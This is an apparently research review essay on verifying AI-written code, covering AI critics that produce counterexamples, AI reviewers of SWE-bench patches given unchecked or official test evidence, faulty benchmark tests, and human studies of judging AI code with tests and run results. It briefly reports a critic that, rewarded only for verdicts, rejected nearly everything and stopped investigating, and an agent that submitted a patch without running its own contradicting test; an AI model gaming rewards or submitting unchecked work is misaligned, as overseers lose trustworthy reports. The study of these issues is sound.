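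REFUTE shows that wrong expected outputs can produce many false counterexamples. In one experiment, models had to write a random input generator and a slow but simple solution, then search for an input on which their solution and the wrong program disagreed. On average, 35% of the attempts ended in a false counterexample, usually because the model's own solution was wrong. For o3-mini, this kind of mistake accounted for 32% of attempts, while only 8.3% ended in a real counterexample. A judge without a reference solution would have seen about four false counterexamples from o3-mini for every real one. Since every program in REFUTE is wrong, a judge who believed the false counterexamples would still have been correct to reject the programs, but on a correct program the same mistakes would produce false flaw claims.

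Majority voting can filter out some tests with wrong expected outputs. Prasad and colleagues had the model work out the expected output eight times and kept the test only if more than half of the answers agreed. They used the tests to help the 7B model repair faulty functions. The model repaired 37.5% of the functions with voting and 26.2% without it.

### What a judge loses by insisting on a counterexample

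Suppose a judge rejects a contest program only if the critic supplies an input that passes the validator and breaks the program. No such input exists for a correct program, so the judge rejects almost no correct programs, but it accepts every wrong program that the critic can't break.

Deng and colleagues' second benchmark can be used to estimate both effects. It contains correct and wrong programs for problems from the 2026 USACO contests, and the harder part has 210 correct programs and 420 wrong ones. For each program, the critic gives a verdict, a written diagnosis and, if it claims a bug that an input could expose, a script that prints such an input. Deng and colleagues tested existing models and Arbiter, a fairly small model they had trained for the task. Of the four models in this table, only Arbiter could run code.

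| Critic | Wrong programs with a proposed counterexample | Wrong programs with a working counterexample | Correct programs that the critic did not accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.1% | 92.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.9% | 87.6% | 32.4% |
| Arbiter | 92.5% | 79.4% | 32.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.3% | 36.8% | 49.7% |

A judge who relied on GPT-5.5's verdicts alone would reject about 96% of the wrong programs and about a fifth of the correct ones. Requiring a working counterexample would lower the share of wrong programs rejected by about four percentage points and prevent nearly all of the rejections of correct programs. With GPT-OSS-120B, the same rule would also protect correct programs, but the judge would miss more than half of the wrong programs for which the model had tried to find a counterexample.

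The loss also depends on how subtle the flaws are. Among wrong UOJ programs that had passed the standard tests, GPT-5.5 rejected 89.9% but found a working counterexample for only 77.0%. Requiring a working counterexample would therefore discard about one in seven of its correct rejections. GPT-5.5 failed to recognise the other 10% as wrong, and no rule about evidence would recover those.

Deng and colleagues also had three competitive programmers check 400 of Arbiter's written diagnoses. Where Arbiter had supplied a counterexample and the program compiled, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the incorrect or vacuous ones. Requiring a working counterexample would therefore have excluded 28.4% of these correct diagnoses. The first rate is about seven times the second, so a working counterexample is strong evidence for a diagnosis, but the 10.3% is partly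 a result of how the programmers labelled the cases. If Arbiter claimed a bug in a program with full official marks, the programmers counted the diagnosis as incorrect unless a counterexample confirmed it. More than half of the incorrect diagnoses were labelled under this rule, so none of those could have a working counterexample.

Rewarding counterexamples also made the critic investigate more. In an early training run, Deng and colleagues rewarded it only for a correct verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, it could do well by rejecting nearly everything, and its average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one. In the final version, a correct rejection without a working counterexample earned at most a fifth of the full reward, except when the code did not compile. The trained critic, Arbiter, found working counterexamples for 62.7% of the wrong programs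 across both benchmarks, up from 40.6% before training.

The written diagnosis was still more useful than the counterexample script for fixing a program. In another experiment, models revised wrong programs after receiving Arbiter's verdict with either its diagnosis or the script that generated its counterexample. The diagnosis led to better scores in ten of twelve comparisons, and adding the script to the diagnosis did not consistently improve scores.

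## The same AI reviewer with unchecked and checked evidence

A contest program has an exact problem statement and a reference solution held by the site. Most patches to real software have neither, and a patch can look right because its flaw is something the author left out. Guo and colleagues gave AI reviewers such patches and varied the evidence provided. Each reviewer judged the same patches with different evidence, so differences in its verdicts come mostly from the evidence rather than the reviewer's ability.

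The patches came from SWE-bench, a benchmark built on real issues from open-source projects. A coding agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. It never sees the official tests that decide whether the patch is correct. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. The others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch.

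The main data set has 154 traces from GPT-5.4. A trace is the record of one attempt, with the patch, the agent's commands and their output, and sometimes a closing summary. By the official tests, 101 attempts were defective: 76 omitted something required, 9 broke existing behaviour, and 16 changed no code. Another 59 traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44 of them defective. The agents had only 12 turns per task, so they probably failed more often than they would in normal use. The researchers used 32 of the GPT-5.4 traces, all from the web framework Django, to design the experiment and kept the other 122 for the evaluation.

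The six reviewers were all older or smaller than GPT-5.4, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on an ordinary computer, to Qwen3 235B and GPT-4.1. In the main comparisons, each reviewer voted accept, reject or uncertain five times on each patch, and the majority vote became its verdict. An "uncertain" verdict counts as neither a catch nor an over-rejection, so a reviewer can lower both rates by answering "uncertain" more often. Guo and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of patches that the reviewer accepts or rejects, and risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong.

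### A missing case in Django

One of the issues concerns `__isnull`, a Django filter that finds database records with an empty field. Programmers are supposed to give it the value `True` or `False`, but Django also accepted other values, sometimes with confusing results. The issue asked for an error in those cases. GPT-5.4 added this check, where `self.rhs` is the value the programmer supplied:

```python
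if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

This check looks right but lets the integer 1 through, because Python treats 1 as equal to `True` and so `1 in (True, False)` is true. Checking the value's type, for example with `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`, would have stopped the 1.

GPT-5.4 also wrote a test that expects an error for the value 1. That test would have failed on its own patch, but the agent never managed to run it. In its last attempts, the test runner found no tests, and the agent submitted the patch anyway. A reviewer who saw only the patch would see a plausible check and a seemingly matching test, with nothing to indicate that they contradict each other.

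Llama accepted the patch in all five votes when it saw only the issue and the patch. It rejected the patch in all five when it also received notes on the patch, including a remark that the check "can be surprising for 0/1", and again in all five when told that an official test had failed. The remark was correct, but Llama's rejection is weak evidence that it understood the remark, because with notes of this kind it also rejected about three-quarters of the correct patches in the main data set.

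### Reviewing with unchecked notes

When shown only the patch, Llama accepted all nine patches with omissions in the design set, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects. Reviewers rejected hardly any correct patches, but only because they accepted almost everything. Showing them the full trace did not solve the problem. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B caught only 17% of the omissions with the full trace, and none of the six reviewers best balanced catching defects against wrongly rejecting correct patches in that condition.

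A separate experiment shows that the reviewers could use a correct claim about a flaw when given one. The researchers took 15 correct patches and deleted one branch from each, so that the code still ran but did not handle every case. With organised notes that did not name the missing branch, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these patches and Llama caught 7%. When the notes named it, both models caught all 15. An empty section in place of the claim did not produce this gain, so the improvement came from the claim itself.

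In the report's terms, these written claims had a 100% confirmation rate without any executable evidence. But the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it, and they did not give the reviewers any false claims about correct patches. The experiment therefore has no false acceptance rate to compare with the 100%.

For the real patches, a program compiled the notes. They listed the changed code, the requirements in the issue, possible omissions and the results of any commands the agent had run. Nothing independently checked whether the listed problems were real. For example, the notes on a correct patch to a PHP tool included a warning that the patch changed a test file and contained words from the issue. They also listed several failed test runs, at least some of which failed because the agent's environment lacked the necessary software.

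With such notes, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects in the design set and rejected 86% of the correct patches. These are small numbers, 10 of 11 defects and 18 of 21 correct patches, but the larger held-out set shows the same problem:

| Reviewer | Catch with unchecked notes | Over-rejection with unchecked notes | Catch with official results | Over-rejection with official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
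| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Llama and Qwen2.5 72B were slightly more likely to reject a correct patch than a defective one. Qwen3 235B had the best ratio of the six, but even it was only about one and a half times as likely to reject a defective patch as a correct one. It rejected few correct patches, but it also caught the smallest share of the defective ones in the group, although it is much larger than Llama. The notes mainly changed how often reviewers rejected patches, and did little to help them tell defective patches from correct ones.

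Some reviewers responded to unchecked notes by not deciding. Two further sets of traces contained 61 correct patches in total, and three reviewers who had the notes accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of them. Llama rejected 37, while GPT-4.1 was uncertain about 40. The notes for the PHP patch included guidance that missing test results should prevent a confident acceptance, so GPT-4.1 may just have been following that guidance. With the official results and no unchecked warnings, the three reviewers accepted 49, 61 and 61.

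### Reviewing with the official test results

For the two right-hand columns of the table, the reviewers were told whether the patch had passed the official tests. The researchers prepared this evidence with and without the unchecked warnings. For each reviewer, they chose the version that led it to wrongly reject fewer patches in the design set, then used that version on the 122 held-out patches. Five of the six reviewers caught more defects and wrongly rejected fewer correct patches, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 judged every patch correctly. Those two also made no mistakes on the Gemini traces, where Llama caught all 44 defects and wrongly rejected one of the 15 correct patches.

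These scores partly result from the experiment's design. The researchers labelled a patch as correct if it passed the official tests, and the reviewer's evidence included the result of those tests. A short program that copied this result into its verdict would score 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore call the experiment an upper-bound diagnostic, and do not present it as something a real reviewer could do.

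The prompt may have made the task even easier. Guo and colleagues print a prompt that tells the reviewer to reject a patch if relevant official tests failed, and to accept it if they passed and no concrete obstacle is visible. They write in one appendix that every reviewer call used this prompt, but in another they link these rules to only some of the experiments. A reviewer given these rules only has to read the test result and follow the instruction, without deciding how much the result is worth.

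Qwen2.5 72B rejected 47% of the correct patches even though its input showed that they had passed. The researchers ran it again on all 154 traces and examined 198 wrongful rejections. In 173 of them, the model's explanation contradicted the evidence it quoted. For example, it wrote that the official tests had failed and then cited the line stating that they had passed. It often treated the agent's own failed commands as decisive. Explicit instructions to rely on the official results did not fix this. With those instructions and without the unchecked warnings, the smaller Qwen2.5 32B rejected 44 of 53 correct patches, so its good result in the table depended on the format and the prompt.

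Llama made the same kind of mistake with the PHP patch. It voted to reject all five times, and in one vote it misquoted "passed" as "failed". Guo and colleagues suggest that it confused the test result with the issue text, which describes at length how the software misbehaved before the patch. They recommend that a program act directly on a decisive result, so that a small model does not have to interpret it.

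A program can reject an empty patch without using a model. Of 137 attempts that had changed no code, Llama accepted 64 when it was given only the issue and the patch, and GPT-4.1 was uncertain about 126.

### Replacing the official tests with generated ones

A reviewer of a new patch has no official tests that define the right answer. To see how much of the improvement would survive without them, Guo and colleagues built a sequence of checks that stops as soon as one produces a decision:

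1. If the patch changes no code, reject it.
2. If a static check, which examines code without running it, finds an error that the patch caused, such as a name that nothing defines, reject the patch.
3. Otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the issue and the patch and writes a test. The test counts only if it fails on the unpatched code. If it still fails on the patched code, reject the patch. If it now passes, accept the patch.
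4. If there is still no decision, Llama 3.1 8B reviews the patch and may answer "uncertain".

The researchers fixed this design before running it on the evaluation data. One GPT-5.4 trace was unavailable, which left 121:

| Traces | Coverage | Risk | Catch | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 from GPT-5.4 | 89% | 33% | 76% | 66% |
| 59 from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 26% | 80% | 67% |

Rejecting every GPT-5.4 patch in this set would have been wrong 26% of the time, while the sequence was wrong on 33% of those it decided. For the Gemini patches, rejecting everything would have been wrong 25% of the time, about the same as the sequence. Rejecting everything is useless in practice, but the sequence came close to doing so. The published rates imply that it accepted only four of the 32 correct GPT-5.4 patches, rejected 21 and left seven undecided.

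The generated tests caused few of those 21 wrongful rejections. The first three checks settled only 36 of the 121 cases. The other 85 went to Llama, which judged them from evidence that contained no decisive check and made 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections. At least 14 of the 36 settled cases were empty submissions, so the static check and the generated tests together decided at most 22.

The accuracy figures given earlier for the generated tests, 82% for rejections and 30% for acceptances, also come from few cases. If both refer to the GPT-5.4 evaluation set, they match nine correct rejections out of 11 and three correct acceptances out of 10. About 70% of the patches were defective, leaving out the empty submissions, which never reached this stage. A failing test therefore made a defect only somewhat more likely, and a passing test didn't change the likelihood. With so few cases, even the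 effect of a failing test could be due to chance.

Guo and colleagues tried to get the tests to decide more patches. They suspected that some tests had not worked because the software environment was wrong, so they reran 18 of them in faithful copies of the projects' environments. This produced no more decisions, because the tests themselves were faulty. Better support for each project's test system and a loop for repairing broken tests together raised the number of design-set patches that a test could decide from 13 to 16 out of 32.

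Letting Gemini see the patch also risked tests that would accept whatever the patch did. The researchers found no test that passed on the agent's patch but failed on the human reference fix, and the tests were worse when Gemini wrote them without seeing the patch. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and a newer model might write better tests, but the study has no comparison that shows how much better.

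They also let GPT-4.1 read files, search the project and run commands itself. On 40 of the GPT-5.4 patches, it reached a decision on 55%, and 36% of those decisions were wrong. In the same sample, 46% of the decisions from the sequence of checks were wrong. The comparison favours the reviewer with tools because it could avoid hard cases by declining to decide. But that reviewer used its tools very little, averaging fewer than one command per patch, so the comparison is a poor guide to what a reviewer could do by writing and running several tests.

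### Requiring the test to fail before the patch

The rule that a generated test must first fail on the unpatched code removes tests that have nothing to do with the issue, because a test that already passes on the old code cannot show that anything has changed. In one Django example, uploaded files could get different access permissions depending on how Django had handled them. The generated test required every file to have permissions 644. On the old code, one file had 600, so the test failed for the right reason. The test passed on the patched code, and the patch was correct.

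The rule excludes tests that fail because of a missing package or a setup mistake. During development, an unrelated execution error led the reviewer to reject four of five correct patches. The static check needed a similar restriction because, without one, it rejected two correct patches for errors that were already in the code.

A test can fail before the patch for a relevant reason and still check too little. For another Django issue, the generated test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's patch, so anyone relying on that sequence would accept the patch. But the patch failed the official tests. The generated test missed the problem because it covered only part of the required behaviour.

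Other tests check for behaviour that the issue did not require. In another Django case, the generated test failed for this reason on the old code, the agent's patch and the human reference fix. Running the test on the reference fix exposes the mistake, but in ordinary review no reference fix exists yet.

The rule can't detect a wrong expected result either, such as the 0 that a reviewer might assume for `average([])`. If a patch replaces the `ZeroDivisionError` with a clear message that the list must not be empty, a test that requires 0 fails both before and after the patch. The test therefore satisfies the rule and leads the judge to reject a reasonable patch. Even a test that no program could pass would satisfy the rule if its failure looked like missing behaviour.

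The sequence also discards tests showing that a patch broke something that used to work, because these tests pass on the old code and fail on the new code, the opposite of what the rule requires. Nine of the GPT-5.4 patches were defective in this way. SWE-bench uses separate regression tests for such flaws, and a reviewer would need something similar to demonstrate them.

### Official tests that reject correct code

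SWE-bench's own tests meet a stricter standard than the generated ones. They include tests that fail before a fix accepted by the project's developers and pass after it. At least one solution therefore passes, but other correct solutions may still fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, one of the two collections from which Guo and colleagues took their main tasks. OpenAI had created this collection of 500 problems in 2024 to exclude problems with bad tests or unclear descriptions, and three experts had reviewed each candidate. The audit covered the problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any that one of them had flagged.

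The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. These percentages do not apply to the whole collection, because the problems o3 failed were more likely to have tests that reject correct code. The audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, but did not examine all 500.

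One faulty test concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asked a diagram generator in Pylint to show the types that programmers had written in their code. The developers' fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file begins by importing it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. A programmer could solve the problem with a function of another name, or without a new function, and the test file would still stop with an import error before checking any diagrams. The test formally satisfies the fail-before-the-patch rule because it fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix, but the failure on the old code shows only that the name `get_annotation` is missing.

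In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers fixed three issues in one change. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described issue and failed because of the other two.

Models sometimes pass such tests anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model may therefore pass such a test because it has memorized the developers' solution, while a correct patch from a programmer who has never seen that solution would fail.

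OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the tasks, tests and models' attempts in the public set of 731 tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts omit any broken tasks among them.

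"Broken" includes tests that are too lenient as well as too strict. The engineers named low coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the full set, while the agent-assisted review put this at 4.1%. Without these tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark still has some other main fault, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. Some of those tasks had tests that required the exact class names the original developers had chosen.

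Some of the 101 "defective" attempts in Guo and colleagues' study may also be correct patches that faulty official tests rejected. OpenAI's 59.4% can't be used to estimate how many, because it comes from 138 problems that o3 had trouble with over many runs, whereas GPT-5.4 had 12 turns and may have failed on easier problems. A reviewer would lose a point for recognising that such a patch was correct and gain one for copying the failing test result.

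The Django example may have this problem. It appears to come from Ericson's ticket, *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*. The developer handling the ticket first declined to change Django's behaviour, then agreed that it should raise an error and proposed code that checked the value's type. He later decided that many people probably used 1 and 0 with this filter, so he suggested a warning in Django 3.1 and an error only in version 4.0. The change that closed the ticket followed this plan and only discouraged the old usage, although the ticket's description still specified an error.

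The official test came with that change, so it probably checks for the warning. A later copy of Django's tests for these filters, distributed by Debian Linux, imports the class for such a warning. If the official test does require the warning, a patch that raised an error for every value other than `True` and `False` would fail, even though it followed the description exactly. GPT-5.4's patch was wrong in any case, because it let the integer 1 through. But the failed test would not then show this mistake, because the patch would still fail if the faulty check were replaced with `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`.

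## People judging code with tests and run results in front of them

The judges in Guo and colleagues' study were all models. Experiments with people are smaller, and most measure how well programmers tell correct code from wrong code, not whether they accept a particular flaw claim. A direct experiment would give people the same true and false claims, some with only a written argument and others with a runnable test. Published trials of this kind are hard to find and may not exist. The nearest studies gave programmers tests, debugger output or live values and measured how well they judged AI-written code.

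### Answering questions about tests before seeing code

Suppose a programmer asks an AI for `text_lowercase_underscore`, a function that returns true if a string contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The programmer means exactly two sequences, as in `aa_bb`. But the description could also cover `aa_bb_cc`, and the AI may write several plausible programs that return different results for it.

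*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that asks the programmer about test cases before it shows any code. A model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It gives priority to tests that about half the programs pass, because either answer from the programmer then removes about half the programs.

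In this example, TiCoder first has the programmer decide whether `text_lowercase_underscore("aa_bb_cc")` should return `True`. The programmer says no, so TiCoder drops the programs that return `True`. The programmer then says that `aa_bb` should return `True`, and TiCoder drops the programs that don't return `True` for it. TiCoder shows the programmer the remaining programs and the approved test. The programmer acts as the oracle, but only has to judge single inputs.

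Fakhoury and colleagues tested this with 15 programmers, a mix of Microsoft staff and PhD students. Each did three short Python tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. Every task came with five programs, one correct and four wrong, and participants had up to 15 minutes to say which program was correct, if any. They could copy the programs into their own editor and run them. The first version of the assistant showed all five programs at once. The second asked participants to confirm or reject two AI-written tests first, and the third hid the expected results of those tests and asked participants to supply them.

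| | No tests | Confirm or reject two tests | Supply the results of two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not, and neither were the differences in time. Participants reported significantly less workload with both kinds of test.

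The tests had two effects that the study can't separate. They gave participants concrete examples of the required behaviour, and they shortened the list from five programs to three or four. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time with five programs and 25% to 33% with three or four. The shorter list alone is therefore unlikely to explain why accuracy doubled, although it also left participants with fewer programs to inspect.

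Participants without the AI's tests could still write their own. Three of them failed to find the correct program in the underscore task. One ran nothing, and the other two wrote tests, but none of their inputs exposed the bug in the program they chose.

Supplying a result was harder than confirming one. Another task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the result 0 confirmed it, but when the assistant hid the result, half of the participants answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have confirmed a test that wrongly gave the result as 3. Participants did reject some wrong tests. In the underscore task, one test required `Hello_world` to return `True`, and everyone asked to confirm or reject it rejected it, though a capital letter is easy to spot.

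If the user answers wrongly, TiCoder drops every correct program. The researchers also ran TiCoder on a larger set of problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly. With GPT-4, the chance that the first program was correct rose from 67% to 82% after the user confirmed or rejected one test, and to 85% if the user also corrected a wrong result. Supplying results therefore works better in principle, but the people in the study did somewhat worse at it. The next section covers engineers at Meta, who also answer a question about behaviour before they see a test.

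### Explanations with real debugger output

TiCoder's tests are about what the program should do. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable automated debugging via large language model-driven scientific debugging*, instead gave people a record of what a program had done. Their tool, AutoSD, starts from a faulty function and a test that fails on it, and works in rounds:

1. A model writes a hypothesis about the bug, a prediction and an experiment. The experiment either prints a value at some point in the program or changes a line and reruns the failing test.
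2. A debugger or test runner carries out the experiment and returns the real result.
3. The model decides whether the result supports the hypothesis, then starts another round or stops. It gets at most three rounds.

The model then writes a patch, and the record of the rounds serves as its explanation. One patch in the study added a call to `.lower()`, which converts text to lowercase. The change looks arbitrary on its own, but the record showed that the program had a header spelled "Chunked", with a capital letter, when the test failed.

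Fourteen students and six professional developers each reviewed six patches from a set of 12. They were given AutoSD's explanation for three of the six, chosen at random. They always saw the faulty code, the failing test and the patch, and had to say whether the patch was correct. All 12 patches made the failing test pass, but four were wrong, so participants could not rely on that test alone.

Explanations raised accuracy on seven of the 12 patches, including five of the six for bugs from real projects, and lowered it on two. The overall effect was statistically significant, and participants took about the same time with and without explanations. But only ten people reviewed each patch, some with explanations and some without, so the result for any single patch is based on only a few answers.

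On one of the two patches where accuracy fell, the participants who were wrong had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. On the other, the explanation made people more cautious, and they said they needed more information. Accuracy improved on both incorrect patches for real bugs. For one of these, AutoSD's experiment had failed because the program never reached the breakpoint, and the model then began attributing the problem to the test. Participants rated this explanation unhelpful, but those who saw it judged the patch more accurately, perhaps because it showed how little support the patch had.

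The study compared an explanation with no explanation. No group saw the model's hypotheses without the debugger output, so it is unclear how much that output contributed. Four in five participants said execution results increased their trust in the explanations, but greater trust is useful only when the explanation is right.

A separate experiment without human judges gives a reason to prefer real values. Kang and colleagues had the model invent the debugger's output instead of running the debugger. With real output, patches were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass the tests if the model had declared the debugging finished. With invented output, they were 11 points less likely to pass after such a declaration, so the model's confidence was informative only when it had seen real results.

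Only one of the six professional developers was satisfied with the explanations. Some wanted the explanations to refer to the specification or the business rules behind the code. They said that without those references they had to verify an explanation carefully, and that even a verified explanation was of limited use. A debugger can show that a header contains a capital letter, but a reviewer still needs to know whether the program should accept one.

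### Live values beside the code

Programmers can usually get run results themselves, but it takes effort to choose a value, add a print statement, run the program and find the right line of output. Live programming removes most of these steps. The editor shows the values of variables beside each line and updates them whenever the code changes.

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared eight people who had such an editor with nine who had to run the code themselves. Most were students. Both groups had ten minutes for each of two main tasks, and could choose from the same five AI-written suggestions:

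- In the first task, the program had to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, and the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions was correct.
- In the second, the program had to compute statistics from a table of data about dogs, using the pandas library. Two suggestions were correct.

The researchers counted participants as over-relying on the AI if they submitted a wrong program without noticing the error, and as under-relying on it if they ran out of time before working out which suggestions were correct. Running out of time is a loose measure of under-reliance, since a participant can be slow without distrusting the AI. The researchers counted participants who identified the bug but could not fix it in time as successful, because the study was about judging code.

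Three people over-relied on the AI in the letter-pair task and three under-relied on it in the pandas task. All six cases came from the group without live values, and one person accounted for two of them. The pattern is suggestive, but the difference was not statistically significant in either task. If three of 17 people fail a task, all three will be in the same group about a fifth of the time by chance. Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that easier access to run results prevents over-reliance and under-reliance, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

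The participants' behavior is more informative. In the letter-pair task, several suggestions handled ties wrongly, which was hard to see from the final answer. Five of the eight people who saw live values found the problem when they noticed two pairs with the same count. In the other group, only one person found it that way. Of the three who missed it, one never ran the code, and the others ran only one suggestion on the supplied input.

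One of them had also relied on a comment at the top of the suggestion, which wrongly stated that the program resolved ties alphabetically. The comment matched the requirement, so it seemed reassuring to anyone who knew what the program was supposed to do. Live values could show that the comment was wrong, but only to a participant who remembered the rule about ties.

The benefit of live values varied with the task. In the pandas task, people with live values spent 14% of their time in the panel where they read suggestions, compared with 30% for the others, and reported less mental effort and frustration. Several participants said they learned little from reading unfamiliar library calls. In the letter-pair task, the difference in reading time was not significant, and workload was no lower with live values. Everyone with live values in that task debugged the program, and several ran out of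 time doing so.

### Where people miss a hidden defect

Participants in the TiCoder and live-programming studies could run code, and some still chose wrong programs. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in *Looks Fine to Me*. They analysed the work of 36 people aged 19 to 35, mostly intermediate Python programmers, who each had six short tasks to do with a coding agent. Two of the agent's programs were correct, two had a silent defect that the supplied checks missed, and two had an obvious defect that made the checks fail. Participants had to get the checks to pass before handing in a program, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

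In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The silent defect made it ignore refunds too. For an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the total should be zero, but the faulty program would return $50. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not.

The researchers had usable results for 71 silent defects. They sorted them by how far the participant got:

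| How the case ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they never produced evidence that could have revealed the problem. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the supplied checks, but the extra work often had no bearing on the defect.

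Evidence usually helped participants recognise and fix defects. They produced evidence revealing a defect in 35 cases, recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed only two defects by other means, such as reading the code.

The recognition rate of 30 out of 35 may not apply to judges who receive a revealing test from an AI reviewer. These participants had made the evidence themselves, so they probably already had some idea of what could go wrong. But a failing test may be harder to overlook than an ordinary printout, because it states the expected result.

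In another task, the program had to merge overlapping class times in the same room but keep back-to-back classes separate. The faulty version merged those as well. A participant who entered a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 would see a single slot from 9 to 11, and could overlook the error if they had forgotten the rule. Participants fixed this defect in only one of 12 cases, compared with nine of 12 for the refund defect. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

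In 79% of the cases they failed to fix, participants rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers.

Feedback may have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they chose better checks and read the results better. When they had evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Practice with the format could also explain some of the improvement.

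When the supplied checks failed, a comment explained the problem, and Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily noticed the problem. They give no success rate to compare with the 39%, and the comparison would be unfair anyway because the obvious defects were much cruder, such as a program that returned nothing.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the researchers treat the effect as preliminary.

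### Explanations that are cheap to check

The three earlier studies fit the account Fok and Weld (2023) give in *In Search of Verifiability*. They reviewed experiments in which an AI recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. They claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, whether or not it describes how the AI reached that answer.

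Their main example is a maze that an AI says has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. People can then accept the AI's correct answers with little effort and spend more on the mazes it gets wrong. The approach can therefore help even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

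The example resembles an experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, in which the AI highlighted paths through mazes. Fok and Weld list the experiment among the cases where people and the AI together did better than either alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and so accept wrong answers less often when checking takes less effort. Ferdowsi and colleagues explain the effect of live values in the same way.

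Fok and Weld's table covers 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed which factors had influenced the AI, for example by highlighting words in a hotel review the AI had judged fake. Such highlights don't show whether the review is fake, though they may look convincing.

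The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. In two of the studies, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written arguments. Fok and Weld count the interactive version, which succeeded, as allowing verification, and the other, which failed, as not allowing it. That may well be right, since a person can question an interactive assistant. But the pattern would be stronger evidence for the account if they had classified the explanations before seeing the results.

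The table also shows that evidence can be checkable without being executable, since four of the five successful explanations were written ones. A quotation from a trusted source can settle a factual question in seconds. For code, a comment that points to one wrong character may be as easy to check as a test.

As with counterexamples, a failed demonstration settles little. If the AI's path runs through a wall, the maze may still have another way through.

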